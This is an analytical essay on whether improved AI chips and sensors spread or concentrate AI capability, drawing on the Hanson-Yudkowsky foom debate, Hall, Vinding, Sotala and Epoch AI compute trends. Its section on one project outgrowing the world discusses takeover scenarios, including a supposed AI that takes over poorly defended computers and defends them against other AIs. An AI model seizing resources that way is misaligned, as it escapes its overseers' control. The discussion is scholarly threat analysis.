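# Do better chips and sensors spread AI capability or concentrate it?

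## What it means for hardware to spread or concentrate AI capability

Training an AI model on data and running the finished model, which is called inference, both take very large amounts of arithmetic, and specialised chips in data centres do most of it. Sensors turn something physical, such as light, distance or a molecule, into data, and they supply part of what AI systems learn from and respond to. Both kinds of hardware have improved for decades, and the dispute is over who gains. Better hardware gets cheaper with time, so many people can do what only a few could do before. But the organisations that already lead tend to buy first and buy most, so the same improvement can also extend their lead.

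A new chip can both concentrate and spread AI capability, since it may go to the leader this year and to everyone else later. A useful question is therefore how much a better chip or sensor adds to the leading system before others have it too. That depends on the size of the gain and the length of the head start. It also depends on something harder to assess, which is whether the leader can use the head start to gain an advantage that outlasts it.

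Chips are harder to share than sensor data. A chip serves one user at a time, so when one company fills a chip with its own work, its rivals can't use it. A sensor's owner can send copies of its recordings to a thousand laboratories at almost no cost, or keep them private.

### Measuring a lead

Compute is the amount of calculation that an AI system has available or uses. Data centres hold many models of chip, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. This is the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI processor, that would have the same peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic (a coarse number format that is precise enough for much AI work). The measure leaves out memory and the speed at which chips exchange data with each other, which can differ between chips with equal peak speed and affect performance on real jobs.

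Suppose a leader owns 1,000,000 H100s and a follower owns 10,000. A new chip comes out that is twice as fast. The leader replaces its whole stock at once, but the follower can't do the same until a year later.

| | Before the new chip | Only the leader has it | Both have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's compute (H100-equivalents) | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Follower's compute (H100-equivalents) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
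| Ratio of leader to follower | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Leader's share of the pair's total | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Difference (H100-equivalents) | 990,000 | 1,990,000 | 1,980,000 |

The leader's advantage, measured as a ratio, doubles for a year and then returns to its earlier level. The leader's share, meaning its fraction of the total, barely changes, although the follower's halves from about 1% to about 0.5%. The difference in the number of chips doubles and stays roughly doubled. All three measures are accurate, so someone arguing a case could pick whichever supports it.

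Another way to measure the distance is the time lag, which is how long after the leader another actor reaches the same level. The lag can differ between chips and compute, because the follower gets the new chip one year late but is much more than one year behind in compute. Suppose both stocks of compute double every year and the ratio between them stays at 100. The follower then reaches any given amount of compute about 6.6 years after the leader, since a factor of 100 is about 6.6 doublings. If both stocks double every six months instead, the lag falls to 3.3 years, but the ratio is still 100. Faster hardware progress for everybody would therefore bring the follower closer in years but not in proportion.

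The example also favors the follower because it includes only one new chip. If a chip twice as fast as the last arrives every year, and the follower always gets it a year late, the ratio stays at 200 instead of returning to 100. The disadvantage persists even though each delay ends after a year. Whether it ever becomes decisive is a separate question.

Compute is only an input to capability. The capability gap is the difference in performance between the leader and another actor on one date, and it depends on how performance changes as compute grows. If scores on a test rise by ten points for every tenfold increase in compute, a leader that starts 20 points ahead might be 23 points ahead while it alone has the new chip, then 20 again once the other actor has it too. On a test with a maximum score that both systems eventually reach, the gap shrinks to zero even though the leader still has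 a hundred times as many chips. Real tests don't follow such neat rules, but a hardware lead can still grow while the measured capability gap closes.

### Can one project outgrow the rest of the world?

In the example, the lead comes from outside, through a delivery of chips. An older dispute is about leads that reinforce themselves. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, and whether one project could leave everybody else behind by doing so. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange ("foom" is slang for such runaway improvement).

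Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that picks a set of tools useful for improving one another and keeps nearly all the improvements to itself. It plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. People do use tool A to improve tool B and B to improve A, and the whole set improves quickly when the loop is short and the help is strong. But these bursts of improvement usually run out, and Hanson counts no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

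Hanson thinks the closest thing to a real UberTool was the group around Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 the group could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. It had foreseen later computing in detail and was using its own tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson does not think a few more key insights would have saved it. Tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users rather than within a small team.

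Chip design is perhaps the clearest case of such a loop. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who notes that Intel designs its next chips on computers that use its faster chips, so the company's output directly raises its own abilities. Naam's point is that Intel's growth nonetheless slowed as the company got bigger. One might add that Intel sold those faster chips to its customers, so much of the benefit went to them.

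Hanson then asks what makes the best competitor in a race much better than the rest, and lists more than a dozen factors, several of which bear directly on hardware. Leads grow when competitors start with unequal resources, when past wins help to bring further wins, and when someone can easily grab and defend a valuable resource before others get to it. They shrink when information leaks, when shared technical standards let competitors use what leaks, and when firms need inputs from each other, because suppliers then share in the winner's gains. He thinks leaks have increased over history. Early life seems to have wiped out every rival form, whereas farming and industry produced far less lopsided results.

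Yudkowsky accepted the whole list but said it was missing the important part, which he called recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement or changes its structure. He thought recursivity and the compounding of past wins explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term, and did not see why an AI should enjoy more cumulative advantage than a team of people with tools. Yudkowsky also added several other factors. The most useful here is rivalness, meaning whether one actor's use of a thing shuts others out. Many actors can use one good design unless patents stop them, but an AI that took over poorly defended computers might then defend them against other AIs. Chip designs can therefore spread more easily than chips, because using a design doesn't stop others from using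 it too.

Hanson restated his position in a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which treats it as likely that a single project would come to dominate. Hanson argues that to take over the world, a project has to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, which is already trying as hard as it can. Better software may well speed up the development of both software and chips, but the project gains little advantage if this effect is nearly as strong outside it. Keeping its advances secret stops others from building on them, but the project also loses the revenue it could have had from selling them.

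How quickly the project catches up with the rest of the world depends on the difference between their growth rates. Suppose the project starts with one hundredth of the rest of the world's capability. If its capability doubles every month while the world's stays constant, it catches up in under seven months. If the world's capability doubles every two months, partly through the same advances, catching up takes over thirteen months. If the world's capability also doubles every month, the project stays at one hundredth of it, even though the technology is improving fast.

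Hanson's case also rests on a picture of intelligence as thousands of separate mental modules, each of which somebody has to improve. That picture has held up less well, because one training run of a large model now improves performance on many tasks at once, making progress less piecemeal than he supposed. He also guessed that software might take centuries to rival human abilities, which now looks far too long. His argument about relative growth doesn't depend on either claim. Doubts about explosive growth also remain. Thorstad (2022) contends in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the idea of self-improving AI quickly becoming vastly more intelligent than people rests on implausible assumptions about growth.

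Hanson discusses hardware in two places, with opposite implications for the leader's advantage. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he observes that a complex device depends on thousands of parts, so even a very large gain in one part usually improves the whole only a little. If calculation takes up half of the time a research project needs, a chip twice as fast saves a quarter of the time, and the next doubling saves an eighth. This limits how much the leader gains from a head start. In the review of Bostrom, though, Hanson says that most software innovation follows hardware advances, because the good ideas already exist and become practical once machines are cheap enough to run them. He rightly counts this against the lone brilliant project. But it also means that whoever gets the new hardware first can try those ideas first, and in the two-actor example the leader has that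 advantage for a year.

### Buying from the rest of the economy

Hanson doubts that a project could outpace everyone else alone. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall asked why it would want to try, in a 2008 workshop paper called "Engineering Utopia". Sotala summarizes his argument in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*. Hall argued that while one AI works on improving itself, for instance by developing better models of cognition for its software, the rest of the economy is developing them too. The AI therefore does best to work on whatever it is best at and buy the things that others improve faster.

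This is the economists' principle of comparative advantage, which holds even when one side is better at everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a cat video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers, they get two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

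Applied to chips instead of hamburgers, the argument suggests that hardware spreads AI capability. A developer whose engineers could design excellent chips may still do better by having them work on models and buying its chips from a specialist. The specialist then improves its product partly with the leader's money and can sell the improved product to the follower, which is Hanson's point about suppliers. But a chip-maker has only so many chips to sell in a year, and nothing in the theory stops the leader from buying most of them. Comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from a trade, but not how they will divide the gain or whether the trade will continue.

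In Hall's scenario, AIs begin by trading with people but end up trading with each other, because they think faster and can share insights faster. Sotala illustrates the incentive with a mind that runs a thousand times as fast as a human one. Waiting for another such mind to finish a task might feel like an hour, while waiting for a person to do it would feel like a month and a half. Hall suggested growth from 30,000 human equivalents to about 5 billion in a decade, or one doubling roughly every seven months. These figures are a scenario, and Sotala's summary gives no derivation for them.

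Sotala notes that the speed advantage holds only for mental work, so an AI that wants something manufactured might as well order it from people. In *Human-AGI Integration and Trade*, prhodes reads Hall the same way. AIs would buy what they cannot make, including computers, until they have absorbed the knowledge and resources to make it. Chips are among the hardest things to manufacture, so on this account they would be among the last things a fast-growing group of AIs could stop buying from outside, and chipmakers would keep some hold on everyone else's growth.

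Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, gives a different reason to expect a group of AIs instead of a single one. He asks whether any learner can improve itself without limit. The attempts he knew of all eventually stopped improving, and individual people get stuck in their ways. The scientific community has no obvious limit, because when one researcher's assumptions fail, another's may work. Hall concludes that unlimited self-improvement needs a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so any takeoff would come more slowly than people had imagined.

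Some of the supporting detail was wrong. Hall expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but language models became good at programming early. The claim about communities is harder to dismiss, but it supports the case for spread less than it seems to, because a community of AIs does not need many owners. One company with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a model in its own data centres, give them different problems and starting assumptions, and keep what they find. So if progress needs a community of AIs, only those with enough compute can run one.

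### Many tools in many hands

Vinding's argument goes deeper than Hall's because it questions what a leader would be ahead in. Intelligence usually means the ability to achieve goals, and Vinding holds that this ability comes from many tools, of which the brain is only one. The others include language, hands, machines, institutions and other people's know-how. In a passage that Sotala quotes, thirty humans without inherited knowledge have about as little control over the earth as thirty chimpanzees. Even giant technology companies are a tiny part of the world economy and depend on it entirely.

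Vinding concludes that removing one limit mostly exposes the next. If a million times as many agents suddenly began working on better software, hardware production and energy would soon limit them, and further progress would again depend on advancing the whole economy. He also rejects the idea that technological progress makes a quick takeover easier, because in a more advanced society everyone else is more capable and a newcomer has to master more technology before overtaking them.

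Vinding shows that no one can do without the rest of the economy, which is a strong argument against a lone project. But this doesn't rule out concentration, because everyone could depend on many tools whose scarce parts belong to a few owners. If chips and electricity are the bottleneck, the few firms with most of the chips and the best power contracts are in a better position than before.

Vinding also argues that most of what people do at work relies on tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down, such as how to turn the right knobs on an oil rig or read a face. Nobody can deduce this knowledge from a few principles, so any system meant to expand the economy has to work with the people who have it. If he is right, better chips alone will not let a leader do without everyone else, because chips cannot process knowledge that was never recorded.

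Sotala finds this argument compelling but thinks progress in AI has weakened it. He argues that tacit knowledge is largely pattern recognition, which machine learning is good at. Computers had already overtaken people at recognising faces, the kind of example Vinding uses. At Google's data centres, where engineers had long worked to cut power use, a system from the AI company DeepMind improved power usage efficiency by 15%. The obstacle was data. A 2016 rule of thumb held that human-level performance required ten million labelled examples. But Sotala expects firms to collect the data once it is profitable, and to rebuild their operations around the information the software needs. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, for example, had talked of asking Google for additional sensors in its data centres.

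Data centres are well suited to capturing tacit knowledge with sensors because they are already full of instruments. Oil rigs and hospital wards are less so, and success in a data centre is only weak evidence that the approach would work there. Still, Sotala's reply seems broadly right, and the barrier Vinding describes looks difficult rather than impossible to overcome. The reply leaves open who would end up with the knowledge. At present it is spread across millions of workers, who take it with them from job to job. Once sensors have recorded it and a model has learned it, it sits on servers whose owner can choose whether to share it. So if Sotala is right about how AI absorbs tacit knowledge, the knowledge that Vinding expects to limit concentration could itself become concentrated.

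### Who develops, who hosts, who decides

The word "concentrated" is also ambiguous, because it can describe who develops AI, who provides it as a service or who controls what it does. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for handling artificial general intelligence (AI at or above human level across a wide variety of domains), says that such systems might be expensive to develop but cheap to copy, and so could spread quickly. It also says that the systems might give overwhelming military, economic or political power to the groups that control them. These claims are compatible because AI can be spread out in one sense and concentrated in another.

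Development is concentrated when few organisations can build the most advanced models. Services are concentrated when few companies run the models and sell access to them. Control is concentrated when few people decide which tasks the systems perform, what goes into them and how they are adapted. If a handful of developers published their models for anyone to download, development would be concentrated but services would not. If a handful of companies hosted nearly all AI but millions of customers directed it to their own ends, services would be concentrated but control would not, just as customers of a cloud provider run their own software on its machines.

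Whoever owns the hardware and the model could cut everyone else off, so customers may have control only as long as the owner permits it. This is a particular concern if AI becomes so valuable that the owner would rather use it than sell it. In ordinary times, the owner is constrained by its contracts and its need for revenue, much as a bank holds its customers' money but cannot simply keep it. A government could override these constraints through nationalisation. Whether control is really dispersed may therefore become clear only in a conflict, which makes it much harder to measure than the number of chips in a building.

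If the leader with 1,000,000 chips rents half of them to the follower with 10,000, it still owns 99.0% of the pair's compute but uses only 49.5%, slightly less than the follower. Which figure better describes the leader's position depends on the contract. An owner that can cancel at a day's notice controls close to 99% of the compute, while one that has committed the chips for five years and needs the rent controls much less.

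## How much better chips add to a leading AI system

In the two-actor example, a chip twice as fast doubled the leader's compute because nothing else changed. Real developers also buy more chips, run them for longer and find methods that need less arithmetic, and together these changes have mattered more than faster chips.

### Four factors in a training run

The compute in a training run is the product of four quantities:

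Training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × fraction of peak speed achieved

Analysts count training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and chip speed in FLOP per second. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second but averages 40% of it, because it spends part of its time waiting for data or other chips. The run uses about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Leading models of 2023 took about this much compute to train. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra.

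Epoch AI also estimated how fast these factors have grown since 2018 in leading models, meaning those whose training compute was among the ten largest when they came out. It fitted an exponential trend to each factor, then repeated the fit on 500 random resamplings of the models to show how much the result depends on which models are in the data. The ranges below run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of those repeats, and the last two columns are calculated from the middle estimates.

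| Factor | Growth per year | Range | Share of growth | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36–1.48x | 27% | 8x |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50–1.91x | 41% | 23x |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37–1.71x | 33% | 13x |

Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and each factor's share is its own logarithm divided by the sum. The natural logarithms of 1.41, 1.69 and 1.53 are 0.344, 0.525 and 0.425. They add up to 1.294, and 0.344 is 27% of that. (The shares come to 101% because of rounding.)

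A developer stuck with the chips of 2018 would have only an eighth as much compute, not the 73% that the 27% figure might suggest. Over six years the three factors together give growth of about 2,350x, and without the 8x from faster chips, about 300x remains. To make up the difference, the developer would have to buy and power eight times as many chips.

The three growth rates multiply to 3.65x a year, but training compute measured directly grew 4.17x a year. Epoch AI attributes the difference to gaps in the data, since one developer may publish its number of chips and another its training time. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27x a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct trend. Over six years, total growth would be 2,350x at the lower rate of 3.65x and 5,300x at the direct rate of 4.17x. The chips' share of growth changes little, from 27% at the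 lower rate to 24% at the direct rate.

The fraction of peak speed that chips achieved seems to have contributed little. Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models, in which the fraction rose about 1.1x a year (90% interval from no growth to 1.2x). That would make it about 7% of the growth, and Epoch AI left it out.

The choice of models and dates also changes the result. When Epoch AI looked only at the five largest models, the share due to the number of chips rose from 40% to 48%. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raised the growth in chip speed from 1.4x to 1.6x a year, which compounds to about 17x in six years, twice the gain in the table. Epoch AI describes the results as highly similar across starting years, which is fair for most of them but not for this one.

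Faster chips look more important in data on AI supercomputers, the large chip clusters used to train models. Epoch AI collected data on more than 500 of them from 2019 to 2025 and found that their performance grew 2.5x a year. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide deck from the investment firm BOND, cites Epoch figures showing that the number of chips in leading clusters and the speed per chip each grew 1.6x a year, so faster chips supplied half of the growth. Much of the difference from 27% is because cluster performance doesn't include training time. Dropping training time from the table above raises the chip share to 40%.

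By contrast, more efficient hardware appears to account for only about a fifth of OpenAI's growth in computing capacity, measured on a log scale. Epoch AI estimates that the company tripled its data-centre power in 2024 and again in 2025, while its computing capacity grew about 4x a year. That leaves a factor of about 1.33 a year for more efficient hardware. This factor measures speed per watt, however, so it leaves out any speed that chips gain by drawing more power.

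All these estimates depend on what developers disclose, which is now very little. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares a Google network trained on 800 chips in 2016 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 16,384 H100s in 2024. Gemini Ultra used more chips than Llama, but Google did not report exactly how many. Epoch AI's summary of data up to the end of 2025 lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers have since released stronger models, but they rarely publish the numbers needed for the decomposition.

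According to the same summary, training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. If speed per chip still grows 1.41x a year, it accounts for 21% of that faster growth.

### The limit on longer runs

Longer training runs accounted for about a third of the growth, and training time probably can't keep increasing for long. A developer that starts a long run commits to the chips and methods it has on the first day. If it waits a few months, it can start with better ones and may have a better model by the same date.

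The best length for a training run depends on how fast chips and methods improve. If they together improve at a continuous rate of g per year and the run must end on a fixed date, a run of t years has to start with chips and methods that are e^(−gt) times as good as those available at the end. The work it does is therefore proportional to t × e^(−gt), which is largest when t = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve 3x a year and that the calculation speed a dollar buys improves 1.35x a year. That makes g about 1.40 and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's middle estimate. Its 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

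Training time has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020 in a sample of 38 language models, each among the five largest of its time. If that trend continues, Epoch AI expects runs to reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. The model is crude, and Epoch AI notes that developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips partway through a run, which reduces the disadvantage of starting early.

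If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 2.4x a year instead of 3.65x, and faster chips would account for 40% of that growth. A developer could keep up the old pace only by increasing its number of chips 2.6x a year instead of 1.69x. The chips would not all have to be in one place. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* mentions that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters, and that OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. But a developer can lengthen a run on chips it already has, while it must pay for additional chips, so an end to lengthening runs would favour developers that can afford more chips.

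### Better methods

Compute also goes further than it used to, because newer algorithms need less of it to reach the same level of performance. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that this algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, though the interval is wide, from 2x to 6x. At 3x, a level of performance that takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP this year would take 3 × 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁵ the year after.

Better methods act like another factor in the multiplication, so their logarithm is added to the sum. A 3x improvement per year adds 1.099, which raises the total to 2.392 and lowers faster chips' share of it from 27% to 14%.

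| Gain in algorithmic efficiency | Chip share on the trend since 2018 | Chip share if training time stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 27% | 40% |
| 2x a year | 17% | 22% |
| 3x a year | 14% | 17% |
| 6x a year | 11% | 13% |

An older estimate leads to a similar answer. Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to larger scale. If faster chips supply 27% of the growth in scale, they account for about 18% of the improvement.

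Prices have fallen faster than any of these efficiency estimates suggest. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about 5x to 10x a year for frontier models on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of perhaps 1.4, which leaves roughly 3.6x to 7x. Some of that may come from sellers accepting smaller profits rather than from better methods. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance fell anywhere from 9x to 900x a year, depending on the level. These figures are a poor guide to training efficiency because they are prices for running a model, and a developer can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train. Even if training efficiency did improve 7x a year, chips' share would still be 11%.

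The shares can also be expressed as time. If faster chips supply 14% of a year's progress, an actor with sole access to that year's chip improvements gains about seven weeks of progress at the usual pace. A chip twice as fast, as in the two-actor example, adds about three and a half months. Even if efficiency gains are as low as 2x a year, such a chip adds little more than four months.

Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) shows the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model, rising 14 points a year since September 2024. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute and efficiency combined, the decomposition implies that faster chips supply about 2 of those points, though this estimate is very rough. Models that reason at length before they answer are responsible for the 14-point rate, and other models have gained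 only 6 points a year. Reasoning at length uses compute after training, which the decomposition doesn't cover.

There is also reason to think that 14% is too low. Researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, and experiments need chips. As Hanson points out, most software innovation follows hardware advances, so some of the gain listed under methods in the table would have come later, or not at all, on slower machines. Nobody has a good estimate of how large that share is.

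### What a dollar buys

If a chip is faster because it is bigger and costs more, a buyer on a fixed budget gains less than the full increase in speed. Price-performance measures the calculation speed that a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's P100, from 2016, with the company's recent GB300, which is about 200 times as fast but costs 5.5 times as much in constant dollars. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much speed.

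Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips grew 49% a year in constant 2025 dollars from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. The estimate covers 24 chip models and divides the total peak performance of the chips bought each quarter by the total spent on them. Epoch AI measured performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format, so that chips wouldn't look better merely because they use coarser numbers. The growth is faster than the 35% a year used to calculate the best training length, although the intervals overlap. Using the newer rate shortens the best length only slightly, from 8.6 months to 8.0.

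Training costs fit this reasonably well. On Epoch AI's dashboard, training compute grows 5x a year and training cost grows 3.5x, so compute per dollar grows about 1.43x. On a log scale, higher spending accounts for 78% of the growth in training compute and cheaper compute for 22%. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending.

The gains are less steady than the average suggests. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew only 6% a year between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2024. Chips bought in 2025 then gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the GB200 and GB300. Early access to a new generation is therefore worth much more than early access to an average year's improvement, and early access between generations may bring almost no advantage.

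Chip prices depend on the buyer. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave about 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch AI priced Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies paid their manufacturing partners, and Nvidia's at what customers paid Nvidia, including its large profit. An outsider could not have bought a TPU v6e at Google's cost, so the comparison overstates how good the chip is as a product, though it gives a fair idea of what Google saves by designing its own. The calculation also uses one representative price for most chips and counts chips when their makers sell them, which may be some time before they are used.

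### Running the finished model

A chip's peak speed is a poor guide to how many users it can serve once a model is trained. A language model produces text one token (a short word or part of one) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, along with cached results from the text so far.

Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, each stored in one byte. The chip must read 100 gigabytes from memory for each token. If its memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, the chip can produce at most 40 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic. At about two operations per parameter, that rate takes 8 × 10¹² FLOP per second, which is less than 1% of the peak speed of the chips in the training example.

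Serving many users together helps, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. But each user has a separate cache, which takes up memory and must also be read. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, limits training much less, because training processes very large batches at once. Bandwidth has also been falling further behind computing speed. From Nvidia's A100 to its new Rubin chips, low-precision speed grew 56x or more while memory bandwidth grew 11x, according to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's analysis.

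Links between chips matter because the largest models don't fit on one chip. Several chips each hold part of the model and exchange results for every token, so slow links leave them all idle. How much each of these limits matters depends on the job. *Heterogeneous Computing* argues that the need for arithmetic relative to memory size and bandwidth varies substantially between model designs and between uses, such as chatbots and operating a computer.

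AI agents, which use tools to work through long tasks, place especially heavy demands on memory because they carry a long history from one step to the next. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, has therefore added traffic from coding agents to its public hardware benchmark, which previously sent single requests with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out.

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The estimate is for requests with 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The index accounts for speed, memory size, memory bandwidth, links between chips and the ability to calculate with lower-precision numbers.

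Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, includes a November 2026 finding that capacity for running agents grew 4.6x in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6x. According to iXBT, the figures compare all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026, and the 90% range for the 4.6x figure is 4.2x to 5.1x. The usual count in H100-equivalents, which uses peak 8-bit speed, therefore understated growth in agent capacity by a factor of almost 1.8.

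Most of that gain came from Blackwell chips. By mid-2026 they made up 50% of the world's peak AI computing speed but about 73% of its capacity for running agents. Per H100-equivalent, Blackwell chips could run about 2.7 times as many agents as the rest of the world's AI chips. A company with newer chips may therefore be able to run far more agents than one with the same peak computing speed from older chips.

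According to the index, one GB300 does the work of eight H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory). If both actors in the two-actor example used H200s and the leader replaced all its chips with GB300s a year before the other actor, its advantage in running agents would rise from 100x to 800x for that year.

The index is calculated from hardware specifications, and real systems fall short of it. When Epoch AI tested the GB300 with a model called Kimi K3, it measured about half the throughput it had calculated. If the H200 falls short by as much, the ratio stays at eight, but if the H200 reaches its full estimate, the ratio drops to four. Nvidia, which sells the chips, claims a larger advantage, with GB300 systems running up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the H200. It attributes this partly to fast links that join 72 chips. However, the figure is for only one model at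 one required response speed.

The jump is also unlikely to repeat soon. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, so additions are growing more slowly than the total stock, which grew 4.6x. Epoch AI estimates that the next step, from the GB300 to the Vera Rubin VR200, will raise capacity per chip about 2.2x. A leader that again replaced all its chips a year early, this time with the VR200, would go from 100x to 220x.

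## Why cheaper computing helps small and large buyers at once

Once a new chip is on general sale, every buyer gets cheaper computing from it, including the leader, which has more money to spend.

### One improvement, two effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how money turns into AI performance in two steps. A developer invests i dollars and gets a compute budget b. How large a budget it gets depends on price-performance, written f_h. It then spends that budget on training and gets performance p, which depends on algorithmic efficiency, written f_a:

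b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Better hardware increases the amount of computation a dollar buys, and better methods increase the performance a developer gets from that computation. Either improvement lets a developer achieve more on a fixed budget. Together, they cut the cost of training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021.

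Suppose a dollar buys twice as much compute as before, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance. A model that used to cost $10 million to train now costs $2.5 million. This drop in the investment needed to reach a given level of performance is the access effect. A developer that still spends $10 million now gets what $40 million would have bought before. This gain in performance for a given investment is the performance effect. On a graph of performance against investment, the two effects are the same shift of one curve, measured horizontally for access and vertically for performance, so neither can happen without the other unless the curve is flat.

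Pilz and colleagues imagine three actors: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. Suppose they can spend $100 million, $1 million and $10,000 on each model, and a new capability costs $400 million at first, then a quarter as much after each period. The large investor can afford it after one period, the company after five and the individual after eight. By then the large investor's $100 million buys what would have cost about $6.6 trillion at the start, and it still buys 10,000 times as much computing as the individual's budget. Capabilities spread in this example, but the large investor reaches each new one first.

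The example assumes, not quite accurately, that budgets stay constant, that improvements reach everyone at once and that nobody uses a model somebody else trained. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, so the largest budgets have grown. But a small company can use a model it could never have afforded to train, either by paying for access to a leading one or by downloading an open-weight one. In the shorter, peer-reviewed paper of the same title, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) name rising budgets, proprietary advances and access to other people's models as the main limitations.

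### Ceilings, data and secrets

The value of a large investor's lead depends on how useful extra performance is. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times the compute has almost nothing left to gain there. Performance can also reach a practical ceiling. If a voice-controlled device only has to recognise a fixed list of commands, better recognition of rare words won't make it more useful. A ceiling stops the performance effect for the leader but leaves the access effect intact, so everyone else catches up. In 2023, though, Pilz and colleagues could point to a hard technical ceiling only in a simplified experiment, and the researchers who ran it thought most applications were still far from one.

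Sometimes a little more compute gives a model a new ability, such as adding three-digit numbers. This favours the largest investors, who may be the only ones with that ability until costs fall further. They also have an advantage where firms compete directly. A trading firm, for example, makes money by being faster than other traders, so a slim lead can be worth nearly as much as a wide one.

The two functions also assume that developers have enough training data. Pilz and colleagues cited a forecast that developers could exhaust high-quality language data by 2026. Leading models have kept improving, so a shortage has not stopped them, but scarce data would still make cheaper compute less useful to everybody. An actor with exclusive data would also keep an advantage that cheaper chips could not remove. Better methods would ease the problem because they also reduce how much data a model needs.

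Secrecy is a more immediate complication. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much such secrets matter. They studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. The release period captures methods that everyone shares, and the developer captures methods that one company keeps to itself.

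Shared methods improved 7.5x between the first and last periods, or roughly 3.5x a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3x. Differences between companies were much larger. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer, while DeepSeek, a Chinese company well known for its efficiency, got only 2.3 times as much. That ranking is hard to trust because the estimate counts only the compute that went into each model itself, so a small model that learned from a larger model's answers looks more efficient than it was.

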